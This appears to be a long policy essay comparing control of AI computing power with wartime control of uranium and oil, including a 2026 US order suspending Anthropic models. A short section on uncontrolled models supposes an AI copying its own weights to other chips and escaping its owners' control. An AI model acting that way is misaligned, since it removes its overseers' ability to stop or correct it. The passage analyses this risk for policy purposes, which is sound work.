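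At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials told Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, according to an Axios report cited by Demir in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (2026). At 5:21 p.m., a letter from the Commerce Department suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

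The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

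The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which an export control expert said the department had never used. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and export rules do not cover remote access. Anthropic still complied the same day, since the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

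The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with officials.

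Anthropic had the same chips on 13 June as on 11 June, but for nineteen days it had no power to decide who used its best models. This is strong evidence that a government can remove part of a holder's control over AI without taking any of its computing power.

The order let Anthropic keep the weights and restricted only those staff who were foreign nationals, so its American researchers could apparently continue working with both models. That would matter in a takeoff, when the most important use of a model is research inside the company. An order aimed at customers would slow that research mainly by depriving the company of revenue and foreign staff.

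Stopping a company is also easier than making it do something. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded by telling federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the defence secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The government did not take over the models, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits over its treatment.

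The Defense Production Act of 1950, much of which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the US president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and require companies to fill defence orders before all others. On a broad reading, the president could use it to give the government priority access to a hyperscaler's chips. The original act also included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Seizing data centres would meet the same objection unless Congress passed a law first.

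A court might still rule too late, because in a takeoff of a few months an order of doubtful legality could have its full effect before any appeal ended. Just Security argued that judges would quickly block a compulsory licensing system for AI models that had no statute behind it. But officials have used pressure to get much of what such a system would give them. De Mooy (2026) observed in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies probably complied because resisting would have hurt them more. In August the administration reportedly finished its rules for reviewing models and kept them secret, so developers cannot easily tell what the government may demand.

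### The state where the building stands

A host state can send police into a data centre, but Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that hosting is a source of power for most countries. In his 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions*, he considered whether a country could become an "AI oil state", with influence like that of a large oil exporter. His rough benchmark was the share of world oil production that a major oil power controlled in the 2010s, about 5%. He expected the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" and France's own projects together to reach perhaps 2% of world compute in early 2027.

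Leicht thought the United Arab Emirates was a possible exception. Under a deal announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. He thought the country might have about two million H100-equivalents through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's supply. This was the best case, for a government with ample money and energy and few domestic obstacles to building.

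Even then, the host depends on its supplier. If the Emirates restricted access to raise prices or win concessions, the United States could stop sending chips. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a host keeps needing new ones. Leicht saw more lasting value in being able to get chips running quickly when other countries lack the electricity or permits to do so.

He did allow that in a severe crisis between the United States and China, a host could seize the chips and change sides, and that two million H100-equivalents might then make a real difference. This would work best in a short takeoff, because seizing the chips ends the host's supply of American ones. If the world's stock of compute triples in a year and the host receives nothing new, a 10% share falls to just over 3%, so the threat is strongest for a few months.

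Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin gave hosts more weight in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. They argued that slow permits and overloaded grids in the United States make Gulf energy hard to do without, so each side depends on the other, though unequally. Their own evidence shows the imbalance, since Washington required G42 and the Saudi company Humain to meet strict security and reporting conditions when it approved advanced Nvidia chips for them in late 2025.

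Hosts also have to defend their data centres. Yacoubian and Zabin cite the 2019 drone strikes on two Saudi oil plants, which disrupted nearly half the country's production. A few large data centres would be similar targets, and an attacker could make the host's compute useless without capturing it.

### Models that nobody controls

Owners, tenants and governments might all fail to control the AI itself. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI systems, including highly autonomous ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results such autonomy can have.

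That problem may be fixable. If it is, a lead in compute helps in a different way, because a developer far enough ahead of its rivals can spend chips and months on safety work without losing first place, provided it is willing to do so.

If nobody learns how to control advanced AI in time, the largest holder of compute may just be the first to build a model it cannot control, and outsiders might not know. After a panel on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that companies' voluntary reports had proven insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into the models that companies use internally. Without that visibility, a government would not know when to use the powers it has.

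Owners can always cut the power, but this stops a model only if it runs nowhere else. Once someone has copied the weights, or the model has copied itself elsewhere, a small cluster can keep it running. Barnett adds that a developer could not prove to other states that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had. A copy on a few chips would do research far more slowly than one running on a full data centre, so it would need more compute to become much stronger. Large holders of compute therefore have an advantage over an escaped model, as long as the models on their own chips still follow instructions.

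## Uranium and plutonium, 1939 to 1960

Towards the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain tried to keep other countries from building atomic bombs by buying up the world's uranium ore. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. By the start of 1947 the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, had acquired about 9,100 metric tons of uranium oxide. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, 68.3% of it came from the Belgian Congo, 13.2% from the Colorado Plateau in the United States and 11.1% from Canada. Because the country that held the most uranium was not the one that produced the most, the case can help to show whether holding it or producing it mattered more.

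### From ore to bomb

About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A neutron splits one atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain this reaction. A mill turns the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which can be made into a bomb in two ways.

One route is enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, turned uranium into a gas and pushed it through what War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, describes as "extremely delicate barriers or screens". Lighter molecules get through slightly more often, but each barrier enriches the gas by only a minute amount,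 so the plant used more than five million of them.

The other route produces plutonium, a different element that also works in a bomb. A reactor surrounds natural uranium with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons to sustain a steady chain reaction. Some of the neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract by dissolving the used fuel. This route needs no enrichment, but it does need tons of very pure uranium and a good moderator, which in the 1940s meant graphite or heavy water, a rare form of water with heavier hydrogen atoms.

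A uranium or plutonium bomb needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller lump for it to explode. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would take kilograms of highly enriched uranium rather than tons. Soviet physicists calculated a figure of 10 kilograms at about the same time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but had not published it when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

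A reactor also needs a minimum amount of uranium to work. The first Soviet research reactor took 46 tons and the first Soviet reactor for making plutonium took 150 tons (Oleynikov 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*). Together that is about 2.5% of the uranium in the oxide that the Manhattan Project had acquired by 1947. That was enough to make plutonium, but a fifth of it would not have been enough to start even the research reactor. Above the minimum, more uranium means more bombs, but a country's first bomb matters far more than its fiftieth. Buying 97% of the world's uranium therefore protects a monopoly only if the other 3% is too little for a reactor.

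### Buying up the ore

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, first had to find out where the world's uranium was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes the secret survey he set up. The survey's staff went through tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account.

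In June 1944 the United States and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy uranium and thorium ore and mining rights. A reactor can turn thorium into another bomb material. The Belgian government gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of Shinkolobwe, the Congo mine with the richest known uranium ore. In 1945 the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to withhold their own supplies from the Soviet Union.

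The Manhattan Project also used ore mined before anyone planned a bomb. In 1940 Edgar Sengier, who ran the Belgian company that owned the Shinkolobwe mine, shipped more than 1,000 tons of rich ore to a warehouse in New York, and the Americans bought it in 1942.

Britain was a partner in the Trust but got little use out of the ore during the war. A record published by the U.S. State Department shows that a committee agreed American weapons should come first, after a warning that this would leave Britain without any reserve. The United States decided how the uranium was used because it had the factories.

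In December 1945 Groves told Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, how much of the world's uranium the Trust's member countries and their suppliers controlled. His letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945), gave three figures:

| Uranium | Share controlled | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already mining it | 97% | not stated |
| Large, poorer deposits that miners could soon work | 60% | Sweden |
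| Large, poor deposits, ten or more years ahead and at any cost | 35% | Soviet Union and Argentina |

Later accounts tend to repeat only the 97% figure, sometimes as a share of all known uranium. Groves's claim was narrower, and his letter shows how quickly the Trust's position weakened against a buyer with enough time and money. He told Patterson that complete control was impossible, and he thought the Soviet deposits would probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

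### Groves's estimate and its assumptions

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin traces three estimates Groves gave in autumn 1945 of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. In September he told the War Department it would take about ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to twenty years, depending on its effort. In November he told the Senate that a Soviet project in complete secrecy would take fifteen to twenty years, more likely twenty.

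Several physicists guessed that the Soviet Union would need less time to build a bomb. Leo Szilard told Congress it would take six years. In 1946, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that it would happen in another five years, in 1951. In September 1948, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest. The CIA has since acknowledged that it had very little evidence for its first estimate, in October 1946. The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

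Groves's secret knowledge of the ore purchases gave him a reason to expect a long delay. But War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* explains that he relied mainly on his low opinion of Soviet industry. From May 1945 he consulted American manufacturers about it. Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need five years just to develop the barriers for a plant like Oak Ridge and at least ten to build the plant. In 1948 Groves still wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to the American achievement.

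Rafferty may have been right about the plant, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and did not depend on such a plant. He had estimated how long the Soviets would take to copy one American method, but they could use another.

Groves also assumed that the Soviet government would weigh the bomb against its other needs. Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified the main obstacles, since scarce uranium, ruined factories and the needs of civilians slowed the project most. But Stalin could take resources from a hungry population, and factories from occupied Europe, on a scale that Groves had not expected. Groves knew about Soviet espionage but seems to have left it out of his calculation.

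### Where the Soviet uranium came from

Soviet physicists started with very little uranium. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tons, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021). In May 1945 Laboratory No. 2, the Moscow institute where Igor Kurchatov led the work on the bomb, had seven tons of uranium oxide. Almost all the known Soviet deposits were scattered across Central Asia, and extracting uranium from them cost about ten times as much as extracting any other metal.

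The trouble was poor ore. Ore from Tiuia-Muiun, the oldest Soviet mine, contained between 0.14% and 4.52% uranium oxide, while the ore Sengier sent to New York contained about 65%. To get the same amount of uranium, miners at Tiuia-Muiun would have had to dig and process 14 to 460 times as much rock. The state could pay for this, and from 1944 the secret police supplied prisoners to do the work, but new mines and mills in remote mountains took years to build.

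The Soviet Union's first large supply of uranium came from Germany, already refined. In May 1945 the physicists Isaak Kikoin and Yuli Khariton went looking for several hundred tons of uranium that had passed through a German trading company. They learned that it was in a town called Neustadt after military counterintelligence interrogated one of the company's managers. The Soviet zone had about ten towns of that name, and in the last one they found more than 100 tons, stored in barrels at a tannery. Another group found nearly 100 tons at a factory in Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Kurchatov put the total haul at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds.

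Some of this uranium had come from the Congo, and Germany had seized it in Belgium in 1940, four years before the Trust existed. The Trust's exclusive rights to a mine gave it no control over ore that had already left the mine.

The Soviet Union next turned to mines in countries it occupied or influenced. The Red Army occupied the old uranium mines at Jáchymov, in Czechoslovakia, in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves reported his 97%, the Czechoslovak government signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of its uranium. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, thinks the Soviets may have modelled it on the agreement for the Congo's ore, since their spies had kept Stalin well informed. One of those spies, Donald Maclean, worked at the British embassy in Washington and passed on information about the Trust.

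Across the border in Saxony lay the richest uranium deposits in Europe, though nobody knew this in August 1945. Groves's letter in December suggested that new deposits might turn up in China, Manchuria or Portuguese West Africa. By 1947 Saxony was producing more uranium than the Soviet Union itself:

| Uranium mined, in tons | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 15 | 50 | 129 | 183 | 279 |
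| Soviet zone of Germany | – | 15 | 150 | 321 | 768 |
| Czechoslovakia | – | 18 | 49 | 103 | 147 |
| Bulgaria and Poland | – | 27 | 10 | 28 | 74 |
| Total | 15 | 110 | 338 | 634 | 1,267 |

Over the five years, Germany supplied 53% of the total, the Soviet Union 28% and Czechoslovakia 13%. Much of the work was forced. In 1948 nearly half of the 7,966 people employed at Jáchymov were German prisoners of war, and from 1949 the Czechoslovak government sent convicts as well.

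### How much each source of help was worth

Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the captured uranium had saved a year. The mining figures make this plausible for the research reactor, which started in December 1946. The mines had produced only about 124 tons by then, and it took time to turn ore into pure metal. A year's saving is less plausible for the plutonium reactor, which started in June 1948. By the spring of 1947 the mines had produced enough for both reactors, leaving more than a year for refining. But Kurchatov's engineers learned from the first reactor how to build the second, so a delay to the first could have delayed the second.

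The mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia probably mattered less for the first Soviet bomb than for later ones. Without them, Soviet and Bulgarian mines would still have produced about 230 tons of uranium by the end of 1947. Together with the captured 300 tons, that was plenty for two reactors. A large arsenal would have been harder to build without them, because more than half the uranium mined in 1949 came from Saxony.

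Espionage saved the Soviet Union time on the bomb's design. From 1942 Kurchatov received detailed reports on the American project, which drew his attention to plutonium, and the first Soviet bomb copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. He couldn't tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of work in seminars and left them to do the research themselves (Carnegie Corporation 1995, describing the historian David Holloway's research).

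For three years the Soviet leadership made little use of what its spies sent. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make Moscow waste money. According to The Independent, he told an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." Stalin committed the state's full resources to the bomb project only after Hiroshima.

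Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviets. Richard Rhodes put it at two full years. Alexei Kojevnikov thought the main benefit was that Khariton could skip the dangerous experiments that establish the critical mass. German scientists helped too, mainly with enrichment, which the first bomb did not need. Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on uranium metal, was an exception because the reactors required his skills. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviets could have built the bomb without German help but would have taken longer.

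If one adds the year that Kurchatov thought captured uranium saved to the two that Rhodes thought espionage saved, the Soviet test moves from 1949 to 1952. This probably overstates the delay, because physicists can work on a design while miners dig. But even 1952 is three years earlier than Groves's ten-year estimate implied, so captured uranium and espionage don't fully explain his error. Much of it must have come from his view of Soviet industry and of how much Stalin would spend.

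Buying up the ore slowed the Soviets down, but probably not by much. The Manhattan Project took three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster. The Soviet project took four years from August 1945, when Stalin gave it priority. The Soviets knew that a bomb would work and had stolen a design, so with plenty of uranium they might have beaten the American time. Even then, the shortage would have delayed them by closer to one or two years than ten.

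### Germany and heavy water

Germany had uranium for a reactor but made itself dependent on heavy water, another scarce material. In early 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons a sample of graphite absorbed and concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. His sample was impure, and traces of boron probably absorbed the neutrons. In the United States, Szilard suspected such impurities and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite. Enrico Fermi's team used the purer graphite to run the world's first reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

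The Germans chose heavy water for their reactor, and the only plant that made it in quantity was at Vemork in occupied Norway. Norwegian commandos blew up the plant's production cells in February 1943. American aircraft bombed the site in November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal, German scientists were "only just short" of a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended. With more heavy water they would probably have had a working reactor.

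Even with heavy water, Germany would have been far from a bomb. Lowenhaupt writes that the German project was poorly coordinated and had very little official support, and nobody had begun to build the large reactors and chemical works needed to produce plutonium. Denying Germany heavy water prevented an experiment, perhaps an important one, but Germany had already invested too little to build a bomb during the war.

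Denying Germany heavy water also worked only as long as Germany did not turn to graphite. Historians disagree about whether its failure to do so was a simple blunder. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, did identify the impurity, and army officials seem to have decided that purifying graphite would cost too much while Norway could supply heavy water. They made that choice before the sabotage. With more money and an earlier start, Germany could have switched to graphite, and the raids on Vemork would have achieved little.

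Soviet physicists also had to choose between heavy water and graphite, but with different shortages. According to The New York Review of Books, they had no heavy water, and a graphite reactor needed much more uranium than they could get. A heavy-water reactor can run on a few tons of uranium, so each material could partly replace the other. The 300 tons of uranium from Germany led the Soviets to build their first reactors with graphite.

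### What four years of monopoly bought

In April 1945 Groves told the secretary of war of the time, Henry Stimson, that if the United States kept its lead, its future would be "much safer" and the chances of peace "greatly increased" (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). The lead was total, but for most of the monopoly it consisted of very few weapons. The US government later declassified these figures, though some independent estimates are higher:

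| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear warheads | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |

The United States stored its early bombs as separate parts, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. Officials kept the numbers so secret that few people in the government knew how weak the arsenal was.

The monopoly did not give the United States much power over Soviet policy. In 1946 Washington proposed that an international authority take charge of uranium mines and nuclear plants, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Moscow refused. Communists took full power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain. They were of the type that had attacked Hiroshima, but these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal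 defeated the blockade.

Fear of atomic attack may have helped keep Stalin from invading Western Europe or shooting down the aircraft supplying Berlin. His army was also exhausted after a war that had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, so historians cannot tell how much the bomb influenced him. According to The Independent's account of Holloway's work, Stalin was determined not to let the United States bully him with nuclear threats.

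The United States could have gained more from its monopoly only by using it, for example by threatening to bomb Soviet reactors before they produced any plutonium. A few public figures suggested something similar, but it would have meant another war, fought with perhaps a few dozen bombs, against a country whose army could have overrun Western Europe. The government was not willing to do this, so its monopoly gave it no way to stop a rival from building the same weapon.

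Trying to deny the Soviet Union uranium may have made Stalin more aggressive. Zeman argues that for a short time Jáchymov, in Czechoslovakia, was the only important uranium mine within easy Soviet reach, and that this helped persuade Stalin to bind the country more tightly to Moscow. Stalin had other reasons to want control of Czechoslovakia, so the mine can hardly have been decisive.

The American lead in warheads lasted much longer than the American monopoly. In 1950 the United States had about 300 warheads and the Soviet Union had a handful. Although the American share was still almost 100%, the few Soviet warheads were enough to make an American president consider the loss of American or allied cities, which he had not had to do a year earlier.

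### The gas centrifuge

After the war, uranium turned out to be fairly common, so governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had to concentrate on later steps, most obviously enrichment. A plant like Oak Ridge was enormous, used as much electricity as a city, and was beyond the means of most countries.

The gas centrifuge removed much of that difficulty. It spins uranium gas in a tall cylinder at very high speed, so the heavier molecules collect at the wall and the gas near the centre contains slightly more uranium-235. Each machine passes its enriched gas to the next. A centrifuge plant uses a small fraction of the electricity that a diffusion plant does and can fit into an ordinary industrial building, where inspectors and satellites may miss it.

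The modern gas centrifuge came out of the Soviet project. Max Steenbeck, a German theorist, led a group near Sukhumi on the Black Sea, and Gernot Zippe, whom the Soviets had taken from a prisoner-of-war camp, ran its experiments. Zippe's machine balanced on a needle while a magnet steadied its top, which avoided much of the friction that had ruined earlier versions. The Soviets let him leave in 1956. Between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, and the American government then tried to keep the results secret.

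R. Scott Kemp, a physicist who studies the spread of nuclear weapons, argued in 2014 that supply controls become ineffective when a technology becomes this easy. He examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and found that small teams with modest equipment had often built them without much foreign help. In his view, most countries without nuclear weapons could build them and have decided not to. Export controls can delay a determined government, but a lasting limit has to come from politics.

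Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give controls on materials and equipment more credit for how few countries have built the bomb. It is hard to test who is right, because we can't know whether controls would have stopped a country that never tried. North Korea tried and succeeded, partly by buying through illegal networks. Its success counts against the controls, but its use of those networks suggests that the technology was too difficult for it to manage without them.

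The centrifuge came too late to affect the American monopoly. The Soviets took four years after the first bombs to find enough uranium, while a simple centrifuge that other countries could copy took about fifteen. A supply control can therefore work for a while and later fail for a different reason.

### Compute as uranium

Sastry and colleagues also compare uranium with compute. Miners extract ore, mills turn it into yellowcake, and enrichment plants help turn that into fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train models. Both chains are long and expensive, and their products can be useful or dangerous. The comparison is inexact because a chip processes data and is not the material being transformed. A chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

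People who want to regulate AI like the comparison with nuclear material because governments have tracked that material for decades. International inspectors visit plants and check records, and officials estimate a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track chips in a similar way, from factory to data centre. This should be easier in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear exporters jointly control.

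They also name several limits:

- Enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has a great many, so it is harder to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.
- Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it. Chips give off no such signal.
- Nuclear controls grew out of decades of crises and political fights, and the result is a patchwork. AI may not allow governments that much time.
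- Anyone can copy model weights.

They consider the last of these especially important. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, because every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. Soviet spies stole the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but Kurchatov still needed nearly 200 tons of uranium for his reactors. A copy of an AI model's weights is a finished product, so a thief with moderate skill can skip the expensive training, though a thief with few chips can run the model only on a small scale.

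The uranium case also raises the question of whether advanced AI requires a minimum amount of compute. If AI systems can take over AI research once a developer has a certain amount, a developer with less compute will also reach that point, but later. Suppose the minimum is the leader's present stock and a rival has a seventh as much, as China roughly does on Epoch AI's national figures. If the rival's stock triples every year, it will reach the minimum in about 21 months, or sooner if better algorithms reduce the compute required.

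In the 1940s a delay like that gave the leader very little, because owning one atomic bomb did nothing to speed up the next. A leader in AI could use its best model to develop a better one during those 21 months, which is longer than the 18-month takeoff that the AI Futures Project expects. If progress compounds, the holder of the larger share of computing power might be far ahead by the time its rival reaches the minimum. It would then have to decide whether to stop the rival, and at what risk. The United States faced the same decision in the late 1940s with much weaker means.

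## Oil in the Second World War and the 1973 embargo

Erich Grunewald's essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that compute is a strategic resource like oil, because both are scarce, valuable to armies as well as economies, concentrated in a few countries and possible to control. His example of control is the Second World War, when the Allies had plenty of oil while Germany and Japan could neither produce nor buy enough. He adds that production of the best AI chips is even more concentrated than oil production.

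David Manheim replied that oil mattered because of what countries did with it. The companies and countries that extracted it made a lot of money, but in his view the long-term winners were the industrial countries that consumed it. Grunewald objected that armies in the Second World War needed fuel to fight at all, regardless of oil's effect on economic growth.

Wartime production figures give Manheim some support. According to the tables in Goralski and Freeburg's *Oil & War* (1987), Venezuela produced 885,000 barrels a day in 1945, about twice as much as the Soviet Union, but had little say in how the war ended. British wells never produced more than 2,300 barrels a day. But Britain depended on oil shipped from elsewhere. Oil has to be refined, shipped and stored before an engine can use it, and a country can have plenty of capacity for one of these steps and too little for another.

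### Japan, 1941 to 1945

In 1941 Japan had a modern navy and air force but very little oil. Its wells had peaked in 1937 at 2.5 million barrels a year, less than a tenth of what the country used in peacetime, and most of the rest came from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which in effect ended American exports to Japan. *Choke Hold* (Wolborsky, 1994) estimates that this cut Japan's oil imports by 80%.

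Over the previous decade Japan had built up a reserve of 43 million barrels, enough for less than two years at existing rates of use. Military leaders warned in September that stocks would be very low by the middle of 1942 even if civilians used no fuel, while the United States would only grow stronger. The shrinking reserve therefore limited how long Japan could negotiate. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina, which the army and navy would not accept, and on 1 December Emperor Hirohito approved war. After the war Vice Admiral Hoshina gave the loss of oil imports as the reason for going to war: "Without them Japan could not survive."

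The conflict predated the embargo, since Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and Japan could have regained American oil by withdrawing. But the embargo determined when Japan attacked and much of what it attacked. Japan planned to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, and to disable the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so that it could not interfere. The United States had cut off the oil to restrain Japan, but the embargo helped to start a war because Japan still had enough fuel to fight and would run short if it waited.

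The seizure itself went well. Japanese forces began it in January 1942 and held all the oilfields and refineries on Borneo, Java and Sumatra within two months. Technicians landed with the troops to repair what the previous operators had wrecked, and by the end of 1943 crude output was back to 76% of its 1940 level. Much less oil reached Japan, as figures from Goralski and Freeburg show:

| Barrels a day | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | First half of 1945 |
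|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the Dutch East Indies | 169,000 | 147,000 | 66,000 | 132,000 | 61,000 | 21,000 (whole year) |
| Japan's imports from all countries | 102,000 | 23,000 | 29,000 | 40,000 | 14,000 | almost none |
| Japan's own oil and substitutes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

In 1943, the best year of the occupation, Japan's oil imports came to less than a third of what the East Indies produced. Some of the difference went directly to the Japanese fleet at Singapore and other bases, but the home islands received only two-fifths of what they had imported in 1940.

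Japan depended on tankers to import oil. It started the war with 575,000 tons of them and, by giving shipbuilding priority over every other industry, had 834,000 tons by November 1943. The fleet grew partly because American submarines had mostly ignored tankers, sinking only 9,000 tons in the first year. In late 1943 the US Navy made tankers the submarines' first target, and monthly sinkings tripled. Japan's oil imports fell from 1.75 million barrels in August 1943 to 300,000 in October 1944. The Japanese government had expected 28.5 million barrels in 1944 and received just under 5 million.

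Air attacks on refineries in the East Indies made the shortage of ships worse. According to Wolborsky, one tanker could carry fuel from a working refinery there to Singapore. Without the refinery, three tankers had to take crude to Japan and a fourth had to bring the fuel back, since it took about three barrels of crude to make one of fuel. Short of fuel, Japan cut the initial training of its pilots from 100 hours to 40 after 1943, and had to keep its main fleet near the Borneo oilfields.

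*Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, a US air plan from 1942, predicted that Japan would have ample crude and that refineries would be "the serious bottleneck". In the last months of the war, bombers destroyed 85% of Japan's refining and synthetic fuel capacity. This made hardly any difference, because Japan had so little crude that the undamaged refineries could still have processed many times the available supply.

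Japan had no substitute ready. A 1937 plan called for 87 synthetic fuel plants and about 14 million barrels a year by 1943, but output peaked at 1.5 million barrels in 1942. By 1945 civilians were digging up pine roots and distilling them in 37,000 small stills, each making three or four gallons of crude oil a day. Together the stills could have made at most about 3,000 barrels a day, and petrol made from this oil ruined aircraft engines within days.

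Transport was the deciding factor in Japan's oil supply. Japan's reserve lasted long enough for the first campaigns, and the wells it captured produced more oil than it could ship home. Capturing them would have been enough only if Japan had also controlled the sea routes used to ship the oil.

### Germany and fuel from coal

In August 1939, Germany's stocks and home production together would also have covered only about five months of wartime demand for aviation fuel and petrol, and about three months for diesel. Germany got through the first two years of the war by fighting short campaigns and importing fuel from Romania and, until Hitler invaded it, the Soviet Union.

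Germany's ally Romania had large but declining oilfields. Their output fell from 133,000 barrels a day in 1938 to 106,000 in 1943, while Romanians themselves used more oil. Germany received about 61,000 barrels a day from Romania in 1941 and 52,000 in 1943, including what the German army took.

Most of Germany's fuel came from coal, by two processes:

- Hydrogenation, which the chemist Friedrich Bergius patented in 1913, starts with a paste of ground coal and heavy oil. The plant heats it with hydrogen at several hundred times normal air pressure, and the large molecules in the coal break up into smaller, liquid ones.
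- The Fischer–Tropsch process, from the 1920s, first uses steam to turn coal into carbon monoxide and hydrogen. A catalyst then joins these gases into chains of hydrocarbons. It works at much lower pressure and makes good diesel but poor petrol.

An Allied technical report, *The Manufacture of Aviation Gasoline in Germany*, found that nearly all German aviation fuel came from hydrogenation plants and essentially none from Fischer–Tropsch plants. According to Goralski and Freeburg, Germany produced 129,000 barrels a day of synthetic fuels of all kinds in 1943, nearly 60% of a total fuel supply that included deliveries from Romania.

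Synthetic fuel cost far more than imported oil. In 1933 the German government had to guarantee the chemical company IG Farben a price that covered its costs and a profit. Each ton of fuel took several tons of coal, and the plants needed steel and skilled workers that arms factories also needed. The plants also took a long time to develop. IG Farben's plant at Leuna began production in 1927, twelve years before the war. Japan's seven-year plan for synthetic fuel began in 1937, four years before Pearl Harbor, and failed even though some of the plants were to use a German process.

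This substitute kept Germany fighting until the Allies could bomb the plants that made it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), whose investigators searched German plants and archives in 1945, contains monthly figures. The first heavy attacks came on 12 and 28 May 1944, and the main campaign followed the Normandy landings in June.

| Output of synthetic plants, tons a month | Before the attacks | June 1944 | July 1944 | September 1944 |
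|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fuel | 316,000 | 107,000 | not given | 17,000 |
| Aviation fuel | 175,000 | not given | 30,000 | 5,000 |

Germany's aviation fuel output fell by 97% in five months. Paul Schneider, a German director of fuel production, told interviewers from CIOS, an Allied intelligence body, that the country made about 180,000 tons in April, which supports the starting figure.

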